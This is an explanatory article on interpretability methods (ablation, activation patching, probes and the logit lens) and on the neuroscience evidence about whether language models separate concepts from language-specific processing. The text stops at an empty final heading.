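# Separating general concepts from language-specific processing in language models

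## What is to be separated: particular languages, language in general, and concepts

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and most current models learn from text in many languages at once. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity, ask whether such a model represents concepts and reasoning in a form that does not depend on the language it reads and writes. They also ask whether they can distinguish that form from the processing of grammar and wording. Psychologists and linguists were arguing over how much of thought is language long before these models existed, and neuroscientists have looked for the answer in the brain. Several experimental designs now used on models come from these fields.

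Suppose someone asks a model in French what colour a ripe lemon is (*De quelle couleur est un citron mûr ?*) and then asks the same question in Chinese (成熟的柠檬是什么颜色？). The model answers *jaune* and then 黄色, which both mean "yellow", although the two exchanges share no characters. What inside the model stayed the same?

A model that gives the same answer in French and Chinese when asked the colour of a lemon may have one internal state that stands for lemons, which both *citron* and 柠檬 produce, and one record of their colour. But a model with separate French and Chinese stores of facts would also give matching answers, because French and Chinese writers agree about lemons. Some of what stays the same across the two languages may have nothing to do with fruit, since in both the input is a question and the word for lemon is a noun. Matching answers cannot distinguish between these possibilities,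 so researchers have to examine the model's internals.

### Two separations

Two distinctions are easy to confuse. The first is between what is specific to one language, such as French, and what a model uses regardless of language. The second is between the form of language (spelling, grammar and word choice) and its content (the things, properties and relations that the words are about). Combining them gives four kinds of thing that a model might represent.

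| | Tied to one language | Shared between languages |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic form | A French spelling rule: *c* takes a cedilla before *a*, *o* or *u* where it sounds like *s*, as in *garçon* | Grammatical number: singular or plural |
| Content | A concept with its own word in one language only: German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods | The concept of a lemon |

Grammatical number is the hardest case to classify. A model might well use one internal state for "the subject is plural" in French, English and Spanish. That state would be shared between languages, but it would represent a grammatical feature rather than a count of objects. English *scissors*, for example, takes a plural verb even when it refers to one pair. The shared state also need not be universal, since Mandarin leaves most nouns unmarked for number.

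*Waldeinsamkeit* is the least certain of the four examples. English speakers can have the feeling and describe it in a phrase, though English has no single word for it. The table leaves open whether a model reading the English phrase reaches the same internal state as a model reading the German word, which would need to be tested. Even ordinary shared concepts do not match exactly across languages. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* gives the example of the word for "rose", which carries a notion of romance in some languages but not in others.

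*Language identity* is the particular language, such as French or Chinese, that a text or internal state belongs to. A *language-general representation* is an internal state that plays the same role whichever language the model is using, and it may fall in either row of the right-hand column. *Linguistic processing* is computation about form. A *conceptual representation* stands for a thing, property or relation rather than the words that express it.

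Evidence that a model separates concepts from particular languages is not evidence that it separates them from language in general, and the reverse is also true. If a researcher finds the same internal state behind a French and a Chinese sentence, the two languages have something in common, but it may still be linguistic rather than a concept. If a researcher working only in English finds that damaging certain units ruins a model's grammar but leaves its arithmetic intact, this does not show whether the arithmetic would be the same in Chinese.

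### Language and thought in the human brain

In most people, a set of connected areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, handles language. Neuroscientists call these areas the language network. Their exact position varies, so researchers locate the network in each participant using a *localizer*. As MIT News describes the procedure, they compare brain scans taken during a language task, such as reading sentences in the participant's native language, with scans taken during tasks that should produce little activity in the network, such as hearing an unfamiliar language or solving maths problems. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reviews earlier work that found the network in much the same place in speakers of 45 languages from 12 families.

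*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) brings together evidence that the network responds reliably when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically, follow computer code or listen to music. Logic and mathematics engage other regions, the "multiple demand network", which is active in many kinds of demanding tasks.

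Brain damage can show which abilities a person keeps after losing language, while scans show only where activity occurs. People with global aphasia lose nearly all ability to produce or understand language, yet some of them can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect. *Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and Romanowski, 2005) tested calculation in three men with large left-hemisphere lesions and concluded that mathematics can continue without the grammar and vocabulary of the language faculty. However, the men had grown up with intact brains, and as the British Psychological Society pointed out, the result leaves open whether a person needs language to learn mathematics. Similarly, two abilities in a trained network may be separable at the end of training even though the network relied on one to learn the other.

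Evidence from a larger sample is more mixed. Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025), in *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, tested 104 people who had survived left-hemisphere strokes. Skill at judging which of two clouds of dots was larger had no significant relation to the severity of a person's aphasia. Exact number skills were worse in people with more severe aphasia, and the damage that impaired these skills overlapped considerably with language areas. Part of this may come from the tests, since the exact-number score included pointing to a number that the examiner read aloud and writing numbers from dictation, both of which need some language. Strokes also tend to destroy neighbouring tissue together, even when it serves different functions. The three men are still evidence that people can calculate without grammar,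 since one case is enough to show that it is possible. But it would be wrong to assume that people with aphasia typically keep their mathematical skills intact.

Neuroscientists also dispute the borders of the language network. Forkel and Hagoort (2024), in *Redefining language networks*, argue that language depends on interaction across widespread regions and the fibres that connect them, and that no single cortical area can account for it. Trafton (2026), in *The brain's language network is more extensive than previously thought*, reports that MIT researchers used scans from more than 700 people to identify 17 regions outside the standard network that take part in language comprehension.

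### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues apply the lesson from the brain to models by dividing linguistic competence into two kinds. *Formal* competence is getting the form of a language right, which includes knowing which strings could be words, how to build new words from parts, and that the verb in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" agrees with *dogs* rather than the nearer *bedroom*. *Functional* competence is using language to do things in the world. It draws on abilities that are not specific to language, and the paper examines four: formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation as it unfolds, and social reasoning.

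In 2024, Mahowald and colleagues judged that models were close to human level in formal competence in English but uneven in functional competence. Models have become much better at reasoning since, so that assessment is dated, but the group's conjecture about structure is not. They proposed that a model that uses language as humans do would need to master both kinds of competence, and that this could require mechanisms specialised for formal competence and distinct from the rest. Researchers can test this claim about the inside of a network.

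Meaning falls on both sides of the distinction between formal and functional competence, so "semantic" does not mean "non-linguistic". Knowing what individual words mean and working out the meaning of a phrase from its words both count as formal competence, because the human language network does both. General conceptual knowledge, such as the knowledge a person uses to understand a picture, counts as functional competence.

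Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, criticized an earlier version of the proposal. Some of their evidence consists of grammatical mistakes that ChatGPT made in 2023 and matters little now, but their conceptual objections have lasted better. They argue that the
line between formal and functional competence blurs once semantics is included. The 2024 text draws that line explicitly, though a critic could fairly call it a stipulation. They also argue that evidence from patients shows less than Mahowald and colleagues claim, because two abilities may use different tissue in an adult without having developed separately, and a dissociation after injury is compatible with close integration in a healthy brain. Finally, they argue that language may shape thought itself, since on their account syntax constrains which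 thoughts a person can express and turning a concept into a word changes the concept.

This last objection is the most serious. If putting a concept into words alters it, a model that has learned everything from words may have no concepts unaffected by language. The distinction between concepts and language would then be one of degree, and an experimenter would look for states that depend less on wording rather than states that don't depend on it at all.

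### A shared meaning component in 21 languages

A brain study from Evelina Fedorenko's laboratory at MIT, published in *Nature Neuroscience* on 23 November 2026 (Veerakone, 2026, *Many languages, one common neural code*), shows how one of the two separations can occur without the other. *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, 2025), an earlier summary of the work, describes the design. Speakers of 12 languages lay in a scanner and listened to a passage in their native language. The researchers ran 20 multilingual language models on the text, took the models' internal vectors for the words, and fitted a linear *encoding model* that predicts activity in the language network from those vectors. When they fitted it on all the languages but one, it predicted activity for the remaining language at levels above chance,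 even across language families. A second study extended the test to nine more languages, using encoding models that the team had fitted on other data, some of it from English speakers who read isolated sentences.

The effect is modest, but the drop in prediction for a new language is impressively small. Frontier's *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* (2026), a summary that draws on the preprint, gives average correlations of about 0.23 within a language and 0.22 for an unseen one, with two or three participants per language.

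The shared component may be meaning. De Varda and colleagues ruled out word length and word frequency as explanations, and found no evidence that similarity in syntax or sound explained the transfer. Transfer was also strongest in the models that place translations of a sentence close together. The preprint, *Multilingual Computational Models Capture a Shared Meaning Component in Brain Responses*, concludes that the component "appears to be related to a shared meaning space". According to Frontier, the published abstract omits the hedge.

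There are reasons to keep the distinction between particular languages and language in general. Nastase's *Open reviews* (2025) raised the concern that the first preprint used an English localizer to find every participant's language network, which might favour tissue that responds to several languages. Guo and colleagues studied 112 people listening to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. The fit between model and brain fell with grammatical distance between languages, 2.3 times as steeply in a frontal region associated with syntax as in a temporal region associated with word meaning. This is consistent with meaning being shared across languages more than grammar is, but three languages, each from a different scanning site, are weak evidence. A mostly Chinese-trained model also predicted brain responses much better for people listening in Chinese than for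 those listening in English or French, so a model's internal vectors are not a language-neutral code for content.

Nastase also asked why a meaning that all languages share should appear in the language network if that network has the narrow job of encoding and decoding sentences. The formal/functional distinction suggests that word and sentence meaning are part of that job, and that they can be common to Korean and Spanish without being thought in general. On that reading, the study supports the separation of content from particular languages but provides no evidence on whether thought is separate from language.

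*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) also places shared meaning both inside and outside the brain's language network. It reports transfer between English, Chinese and French listeners in language areas and in default-mode regions. It also reports that models trained on entirely different languages develop similar internal spaces, most of all in their middle layers. *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (Gallant Lab, 2026) reports that in English-Chinese bilinguals, the two languages largely share their representations of meaning, though each language alters them in the finer detail.

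### The parts of a transformer, and four basic tools

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer starts by cutting its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. No layer replaces the vector at a position. Each one adds something to it, and the running total is the *residual stream*. If x is the residual stream at one position, then a typical layer, leaving aside some rescaling, does this:

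x′ = x + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

x″ = x′ + (sum over neurons *i* of *aᵢ* · *vᵢ*)

*Attention heads* move information between positions. For the current token, a head gives every token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. This is how information about *citron* can reach the end of the question, where the model has to produce an answer. The second line describes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Each *MLP neuron* computes a number *aᵢ* from the residual stream and adds *aᵢ* times its fixed vector *vᵢ*. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities, ideally with *jaune* the most probable.

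The model's *activations* are the numbers these parts compute for a given input. Researchers measure or change them, and most experiments combine a few basic tools.

A *minimal pair* is two inputs that differ in one respect and therefore call for different answers. BLiMP, a grammar benchmark that Mahowald and colleagues discuss, pairs "The truck has clearly tipped over" with the ungrammatical "The truck has ever tipped over". A researcher can test content instead by changing only *lemon* to *lime* in a question.

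A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural. If it succeeds on sentences it was not trained on, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it.

*Ablation* means overwriting a component's activation to see what fails. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which may never occur in normal use, so some of the damage can come from the value being unusual. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many inputs, which keeps the component's usual contribution and removes what was specific to the current input.

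In *activation patching*, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another and observes how the output changes. For example, a researcher could copy an activation from the French question about lemons into a run on a Chinese question about limes. If the answer changes from 绿色 (green) to 黄色 (yellow), the activation carried information about the fruit in a form the model can use in Chinese. If it changes to *jaune* (French for "yellow"), the activation also carried information about which language to answer in.

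## What a dissociation can and cannot prove

A researcher can ablate a chosen part of a language model, test the model, restore the part and ablate another, whereas a neurologist has to study whatever damage a stroke happens to cause. Researchers usually interpret ablation results by rules that neuropsychologists worked out for patients, which Bullinaria sets out in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. A patient who does much better on one task than on another shows a *single dissociation*. If a second patient shows the opposite pattern, the two results together form a *double dissociation*.

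The three men who could calculate without grammar show a single dissociation, and reading disorders provide a double one. One patient, KT, could read all regular words and made-up words, but only 47% of irregular words. Another, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Some psychologists concluded that people have one mental module for looking up whole words and another for applying spelling rules.

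### One pool of units, two tasks

Suppose a network has a single pool of 100 interchangeable units. Task A needs 90 of them and task B needs 60. If a researcher removes 20 units, 80 remain, so A fails and B still works. This does not show that the 20 units were specific to task A, because removing any other 20 would have had the same effect, and B uses the same pool. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this to a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run, because walking puts less demand on the knee.

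No lesion to this pool can make B fail while A still works, because B fails only when fewer than 60 units remain, and A has already failed by then. A double dissociation therefore rules out this shared-pool explanation, which a single dissociation leaves open.

A double dissociation does not rule out every explanation with a single pool of units, because performance usually declines gradually. Suppose a network scores 60% on task A and 90% on task B after losing 20 units, but 50% on A and 20% on B after losing 60. The lightly damaged network is better at B and the heavily damaged one is better at A, which looks like a double dissociation. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. We can recognise it by comparing the two networks on each task, because the lightly damaged one is better at both. As long as losing units never helps, a single pool of interchangeable units cannot produce two networks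 that each outperform the other on one task.

### Plaut's reading network

Even a full crossover does not show that each task has its own module. The classic counterexample is a small network that reads words aloud. Plaut and Shallice (1993) built it in *Deep dyslexia* to study a reading disorder in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean". Plaut used the network again in 1995 to argue against inferring modules from double dissociations.

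The network learned 20 pairs of words, each made up of a concrete and an abstract word that differ by one letter, such as *rope* and *role*. It turned a word's letters into a pattern over 98 features of meaning, such as "has legs" or "relates to money", and then turned that pattern into a pronunciation. Concrete words had 18.2 features on average and abstract words 4.7. Ten "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the units for these features and pulled an incomplete pattern towards a meaning the network had learned.

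Plaut and Shallice then cut connections at random, 50 times for each place and severity. Two of the lesions had opposite effects:

| Connections damaged | Share removed | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| From letters to the intermediate units before meaning | 20% | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| From meaning units to clean-up units | 70% | 28.4% | 42.7% |

This is a true crossover, since each lesion damaged one kind of word less than the other lesion did. Bullinaria cites two real patients with similar patterns. PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones, while CAV read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones.

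Yet the network has no separate parts for concrete and abstract words. Both kinds pass through the same connections but rely on them to different degrees. A concrete word has so many features that the clean-up units can restore its meaning from a partial pattern. An abstract word has too few features for the clean-up units to help much, so it depends on an accurate signal from the letters. *Commentary on Thomas* points out that neuropsychologists following standard reasoning would nevertheless infer a separate module for each kind of word.

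The advantage for abstract words appeared only after severe damage. When Plaut and Shallice removed 40% of the connections to the clean-up units, performance on the two kinds of word did not differ significantly. Bullinaria also argues that the dispute is mostly about the word "module", because the two sites do contribute differently to the two kinds of word. That seems right. Plaut's result shows that opposite deficits do not imply a component dedicated to each task, but we can still infer that the damaged parts are not interchangeable. If one lesion in a language model harms grammar and another harms arithmetic, the two sets of units differ in some way, but the difference may be something like error correction, which one task happens to rely on more.

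Chance can also produce opposite deficits. Malharin and colleagues report that in Plaut's study, random damage to a single pathway could impair either concrete or abstract words. They repeated the test with a simpler network that had no intermediate units, making 100 "patients" from ten trained networks. Damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage a few networks showed the reverse. The criterion was lenient, since any larger error on concrete words counted as a reversal. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes such cases as the tails of a bell curve. A researcher who makes enough lesions will find some at each extreme, so an average over 50 lesions is better evidence than two selected cases.

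Small networks make the problem worse. When Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units, single connections in the smaller network were often strong enough to change the output, so one unit could act as a module by itself. Plaut and Shallice's network had only ten clean-up units, whereas a modern language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more.

Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot serve as a general rule for discovering the structure of the mind, and that each case has to be judged on its merits. By the same reasoning, some single dissociations are more informative than the knee example suggests. For example, some people can read familiar words but not made-up ones, which is a problem for certain network models of reading because they cannot reproduce this deficit.

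### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understand completely. They removed one of its 3,510 transistors at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped either one game or two. A transistor necessary only for Donkey Kong and another necessary only for Space Invaders would make a perfect double dissociation.

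Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and none is specific to one game. Presumably some games need an operation during startup that others do not.

The experiment shows that a part can be needed for only one of the tasks tested without having that task as its function. The transistor is still necessary for the game, which fails without it. Lesions might still reveal function in other cases. Jonas and Kording suggest that they might have learned more if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game.

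A processor is general-purpose and the game is in the program, so no transistor could have become specialised for Donkey Kong. Training, however, adjusts a language model's weights to its tasks, so some parts could become specialised. Three tasks are still too few to show that this has happened. To claim that some units are for grammar, a researcher needs to show that many grammatical tasks depend on them and many other tasks do not.

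### Present, used, necessary, sufficient

Studies of language models often run together four claims about a set of units. For the question about the colour of a lemon, they would be:

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The units contain the information that the fruit is a lemon | A probe can read the fruit from their activations |
| The model uses this information | Replacing it with information about a lime changes the answer to "green" |
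| The units are necessary | The model can no longer name the colour when a researcher ablates them |
| The units are sufficient | The model can still name the colour when a researcher ablates everything else |

A probe can find information that no later layer uses. A model can use units that are not necessary, if other units can supply the same information when those are removed. Units can also be necessary without being sufficient. For example, an attention head that moves information about *citron* to the end of the question may be necessary even though it does not store the fruit's colour.

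Ablating a few units tests only whether they are necessary for a task. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) therefore look for *circuits*, which are small subgraphs of a model that are meant to be both necessary and sufficient for a task. A circuit is generally no more than 5% of the model.

A part of a model that is necessary for one task may be necessary for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They first built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on it by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. When they built circuits from individual neurons, the gap was 29.4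 points, but these circuits varied greatly from one example of a task to the next. Whether two abilities look separate can therefore depend on the size of the parts being compared.

### Why damage does not reveal function

Ablating a component replaces its output with another value, which later layers still receive. Suppose an attention head adds 5 to the residual stream along a certain direction, whatever the input. The head carries no information about the input, but later layers were trained on a stream that always includes that 5. If a researcher sets the head's output to zero, those layers receive a stream unlike any they received in training, and the model may fail even at tasks for which the head supplied no information. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zero ablation is more aggressive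 than mean ablation, which would have left the 5 in place.

Mean ablation can also create unnatural states. If a head writes +5 for a singular subject and −5 for a plural one, and the two are equally common, the mean is 0, which the head never writes.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the harm from ablation into two parts. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the current input. *Spoofing* is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or may contradict what other components indicate. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's value with the constant *a\** that does the least damage on average:

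*a\** = the value of *a* that minimises E[ L( M(X, *a*), M(X) ) ]

Here M(X) is the model's normal output for an input X, M(X, *a*) is its output with the component fixed at *a*, L measures the difference between the two, and E is the average over inputs. A constant holds no information about the current input, so this method deletes as much information as zero ablation does, and any additional damage from zeroing must come from spoofing.

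Li and Janson compared ablation methods on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end in "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured by the two usual methods, zero and mean ablation, therefore came from the inserted value. This is one task in one small, old model, and the proportions may differ elsewhere.

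Activation patching inserts a value that the model produced on another input, and combining it with the current input's other activations may give an unnatural result. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. In the example, all natural activations lie within a circle of radius *r* around the origin, and the points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) are both on its edge. Replacing the first coordinate of (0, *r*) with that of (*r*, 0) gives (*r*, *r*), which is about 1.41*r* from the centre and so outside the circle.

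Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless if it does not affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model does not normally use. A pernicious divergence can occur even when the output is exactly what the researcher predicted. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that measuring the distance from natural activations does not help to tell the two apart, since both increase it.

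Some lesion studies are still useful despite these problems. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set parts of five models' weights to zero and found similar patterns of error when they used average values instead. Even so, they treat the results as a stress test, not a description of what each component normally does.

### A checklist of controls

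1. Ablate random units that match the selected ones in number and layer. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, found that ablating the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical rule reduced accuracy by 7.61%, against 1.68% for random units. The selected units also did more harm than random ones when the researchers ablated 0.5% or 5% of units. The disturbance should match too, especially if a few of the selected units have extreme activations. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shifted random neurons by the same standardised amount as the selected ones and found about 1% of the effect. Other results do not survive a random control. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), disturbing random units matched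 the errors of people with aphasia as well as disturbing units chosen with a localizer did.

2. Match the tasks for difficulty, and their material for frequency. Otherwise the more demanding task may fail first, as in the pool of 100 units. Bullinaria discusses a network in which irregular verbs survived damage better than regular ones, but training had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, who report a double dissociation between language and reasoning, used sets of tasks on which average accuracy ranged only from 81% to 85%.

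3. Test both directions, and report each one separately. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) selected neurons for Chinese and for English in 17 models. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but the opposite effect was unreliable. The sum of the two effects was still significantly positive in all 17 models, which shows that a combined score can hide a missing half.

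4. Use several kinds of ablation, and more than one method of choosing the units. Li and Subramani's conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation. The choice of units was less stable. Two methods of scoring importance produced circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1, while one of those methods gave different tasks circuits with an overlap of 0.56.

5. Repeat the experiment in several models. The average effect that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found ranged from 0.76% in a DeepSeek model to 20.91% in a Gemma model. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating selected attention heads in a Qwen model did far more harm than ablating random ones, but a Mistral model deteriorated sharply in both cases, so its failures say little about the selected heads.

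## Reading activations without changing them: probes and early decoding

Ablation and patching can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself. Researchers can avoid this risk by reading the activations without changing them, either with a probe or with *early decoding*, which turns the residual stream of a middle layer into words. However, they may read information that the model never uses.

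### Training a probe

To train a probe for plural subjects, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand sentences, saves the residual stream *h* at the subject in one layer, and labels each sentence singular or plural. A linear probe then computes

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

and predicts "plural" if the score is above zero. Training adjusts the numbers in *w* and *b* until the predictions match the labels.

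A probe can identify plural words accurately in new sentences even if the model has no representation of grammatical number. The residual stream at the word *dogs* encodes the word itself, so a flexible enough probe can memorise which words are plural from its training sentences and recognise the same words in new ones.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. A *control task* gives every distinct word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. *Dog* might always be a 7 and *run* always a 3. The model cannot have learned these labels, since the researcher has just invented them, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang define

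selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 97% accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that, on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. This is one reason many researchers prefer linear probes.

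Selectivity can mislead if the model itself does the probing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) elicited parts of speech by prompting a pretrained model instead of training a separate classifier, and the method scored 74.48% on the random labels because the pretrained model had learned them. As an alternative to selectivity, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. By this measure, a probe that needs a lot of training to become accurate scores badly even if its final accuracy is high.

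Assigning random labels to words only tests whether a probe memorises words. Other shortcuts need their own controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would help the model if copied into another run. Early states helped more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state was. The control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes still beat this control, so they used information besides position.

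*Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting the direction that one probe found may leave the same information in the remaining activations, where a new probe can find it. The deletion therefore does not settle whether the model depends on that information.

### Arithmetic and language in separate clusters

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, used a linear probe to look for the separation between language and arithmetic that neuroscientists report in the brain. They trained the probe to distinguish the two using the residual stream at the last token of each input, then applied it to problems that need both.

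| Input | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|
| General text in five languages | "How do you view the nature of the world we live in?" | Language (used in training) |
| Questions with a number as the answer | "What is the atomic number of hydrogen?" | Language (used in training) |
| Equations | "3\*1-2=?" | Arithmetic (used in training) |
| Spelled-out equations | "three times one minus two equals?" | Arithmetic (used in training) |
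| Equations with a phrase in place of a number | "{the number of fingers displayed in a peace sign}-1=?" | Language (predicted) |
| School word problems | "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber …" | Language (predicted) |

On held-out inputs, the probe was 100% accurate in every layer of Gemma 2 9B after the initial token vectors. The language inputs were in English, Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic, so the probe was not just recognising English. It was not just detecting digits either, since spelled-out equations contain none and were about as far from general text as ordinary equations were.

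The word problems are harder to reconcile with a single arithmetic region. Solving them requires arithmetic, yet the probe put every one on the language side in every layer. If the model had a single region for arithmetic, its state should have moved there at some point between reading the problem and answering it. Kisako and colleagues conclude that the region they found for equations is not used for arithmetic in general, and that the model may have a separate region for each task format.

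Input format could explain the whole result. Even when spelled out, equations look different from prose because they consist almost entirely of number words, *times*, *minus*, *plus* and *equals*. Kisako and colleagues argue that the separation is more than a difference in tokens, because the probe failed on the initial token vectors. But most of their inputs ended in a question mark, and before the first layer the vector at that position represents only the question mark. The first layer's attention heads can then add information about all the other tokens, including what kind of words they are.

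One could control for this by giving each format a random label, much as the shuffled labels above controlled for position. The probe would probably learn the random labels too. Kisako and colleagues found that a linear probe could also tell general text from number questions, and ordinary equations from spelled-out ones, with 100% accuracy. A flat boundary can usually divide four tight clusters in any grouping, even one that corresponds to no ability, such as general text and equations against the other two formats. Perfect separation of language from arithmetic is therefore weak evidence for separate abilities. Kisako and colleagues call for causal tests, such as an intervention that harms only fluency or only reasoning, and in 2026 they compared circuits.

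### The logit lens

A probe can only answer the question that its labels pose. Early decoding needs no labels, because it uses the model's own way of turning vectors into words. The simplest version is the *logit lens*:

1. Run the model on a prompt and save the residual stream *h* after some middle layer, usually at the last token.
2. Skip all the remaining layers. Rescale *h* as the model would after its last layer, and multiply it by the *unembedding matrix* *U*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The score of token *t* is *u*ₜ · *h*, where *u*ₜ is that token's row.
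3. Turn the scores into probabilities in the usual way, and read off the most likely tokens.
4. Repeat for every layer.

The logit lens can work because each layer adds to a running total, so the total halfway through has the same form as the final one and may already resemble it, though it doesn't have to. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens gives implausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that features may take a different form from one layer to the next. Their *tuned lens* trains a small correction for each layer so that the decoded words match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

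### English in the middle layers of Llama 2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (*Do Llamas Work in English?*, 2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2, a family of models whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One of their prompts gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word *fleur* ("flower"), and stops where the Chinese word should come. The model correctly continues with 花. The researchers chose 139 single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations, so that they could read the probability of both words directly from the lens.

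In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the lens output goes through three phases. Up to about layer 40, the lens gives nearly equal probability to all 32,000 tokens, so it is uninformative. From layer 41 to layer 70, it concentrates the probability on a few tokens, and *flower* is more probable than 花, even though neither the prompt nor the answer contains any English. 花 becomes more probable than *flower* only in the last ten layers.

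The same thing happened when the prompt described an object in Chinese and asked for its name. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese token rose alongside the English one. In German, French and Russian, the English word came first even for repetition. Wendler and colleagues suspect this is partly because fewer of those words are single tokens. They did not use the tuned lens, which is trained to predict the final Chinese answer and so would have hidden the English words they were looking for.

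Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama 2's middle layers work in a "concept space" that lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones, rather than translating the input into English, processing it in English, and translating the result back. They also measured how closely the residual stream lines up with the vectors for vocabulary tokens. This *token energy* stayed at about 20% of the value for a typical token until layer 70, then rose to 30% as the prediction switched to Chinese. Most of a middle-layer state therefore points in directions that contribute little to the token scores. The lens does not show what those directions represent, which could include the context and the language of the answer.

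### Why the lens always answers in words

The logit lens spreads all the probability over the tokens in the vocabulary, which has no entry for "a concept in no particular language". Its top results are therefore always tokens, whatever state a researcher puts in.

To see how this can mislead, suppose a model has three dimensions and a vocabulary of two tokens. The first dimension represents lemons, the second is positive for English and negative for Chinese, and the third holds information about the context.

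| | Lemon | Language | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token *lemon* | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Token 柠檬 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0 |
| State A | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| State B | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |

If we leave out the rescaling, *lemon* scores 4.0 and 柠檬 scores 2.8 in state A, compared with 2.3 and 1.1 in state B. The difference is 1.2 in both states, so the lens gives *lemon* a probability of 77% in each. State A contains no English, so *lemon* scores higher there only because its vector has the larger lemon component, as we might expect after training on mostly English text. The 9 in the third dimension is the largest number in the table, but it has no effect on these scores.

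With a larger vocabulary, a researcher could also check whether a state raises the scores of unrelated English words, as B would but A would not. Wendler and colleagues found some evidence that Llama 2's states do. They plotted states and tokens on a map, with distances based on the lens's probabilities. The English answers to different prompts clustered together, and the model's states passed through that cluster on their way to the Chinese one. So the middle layers of Llama 2 may hold concepts and also lean towards English as a language.

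### Do models think in English?

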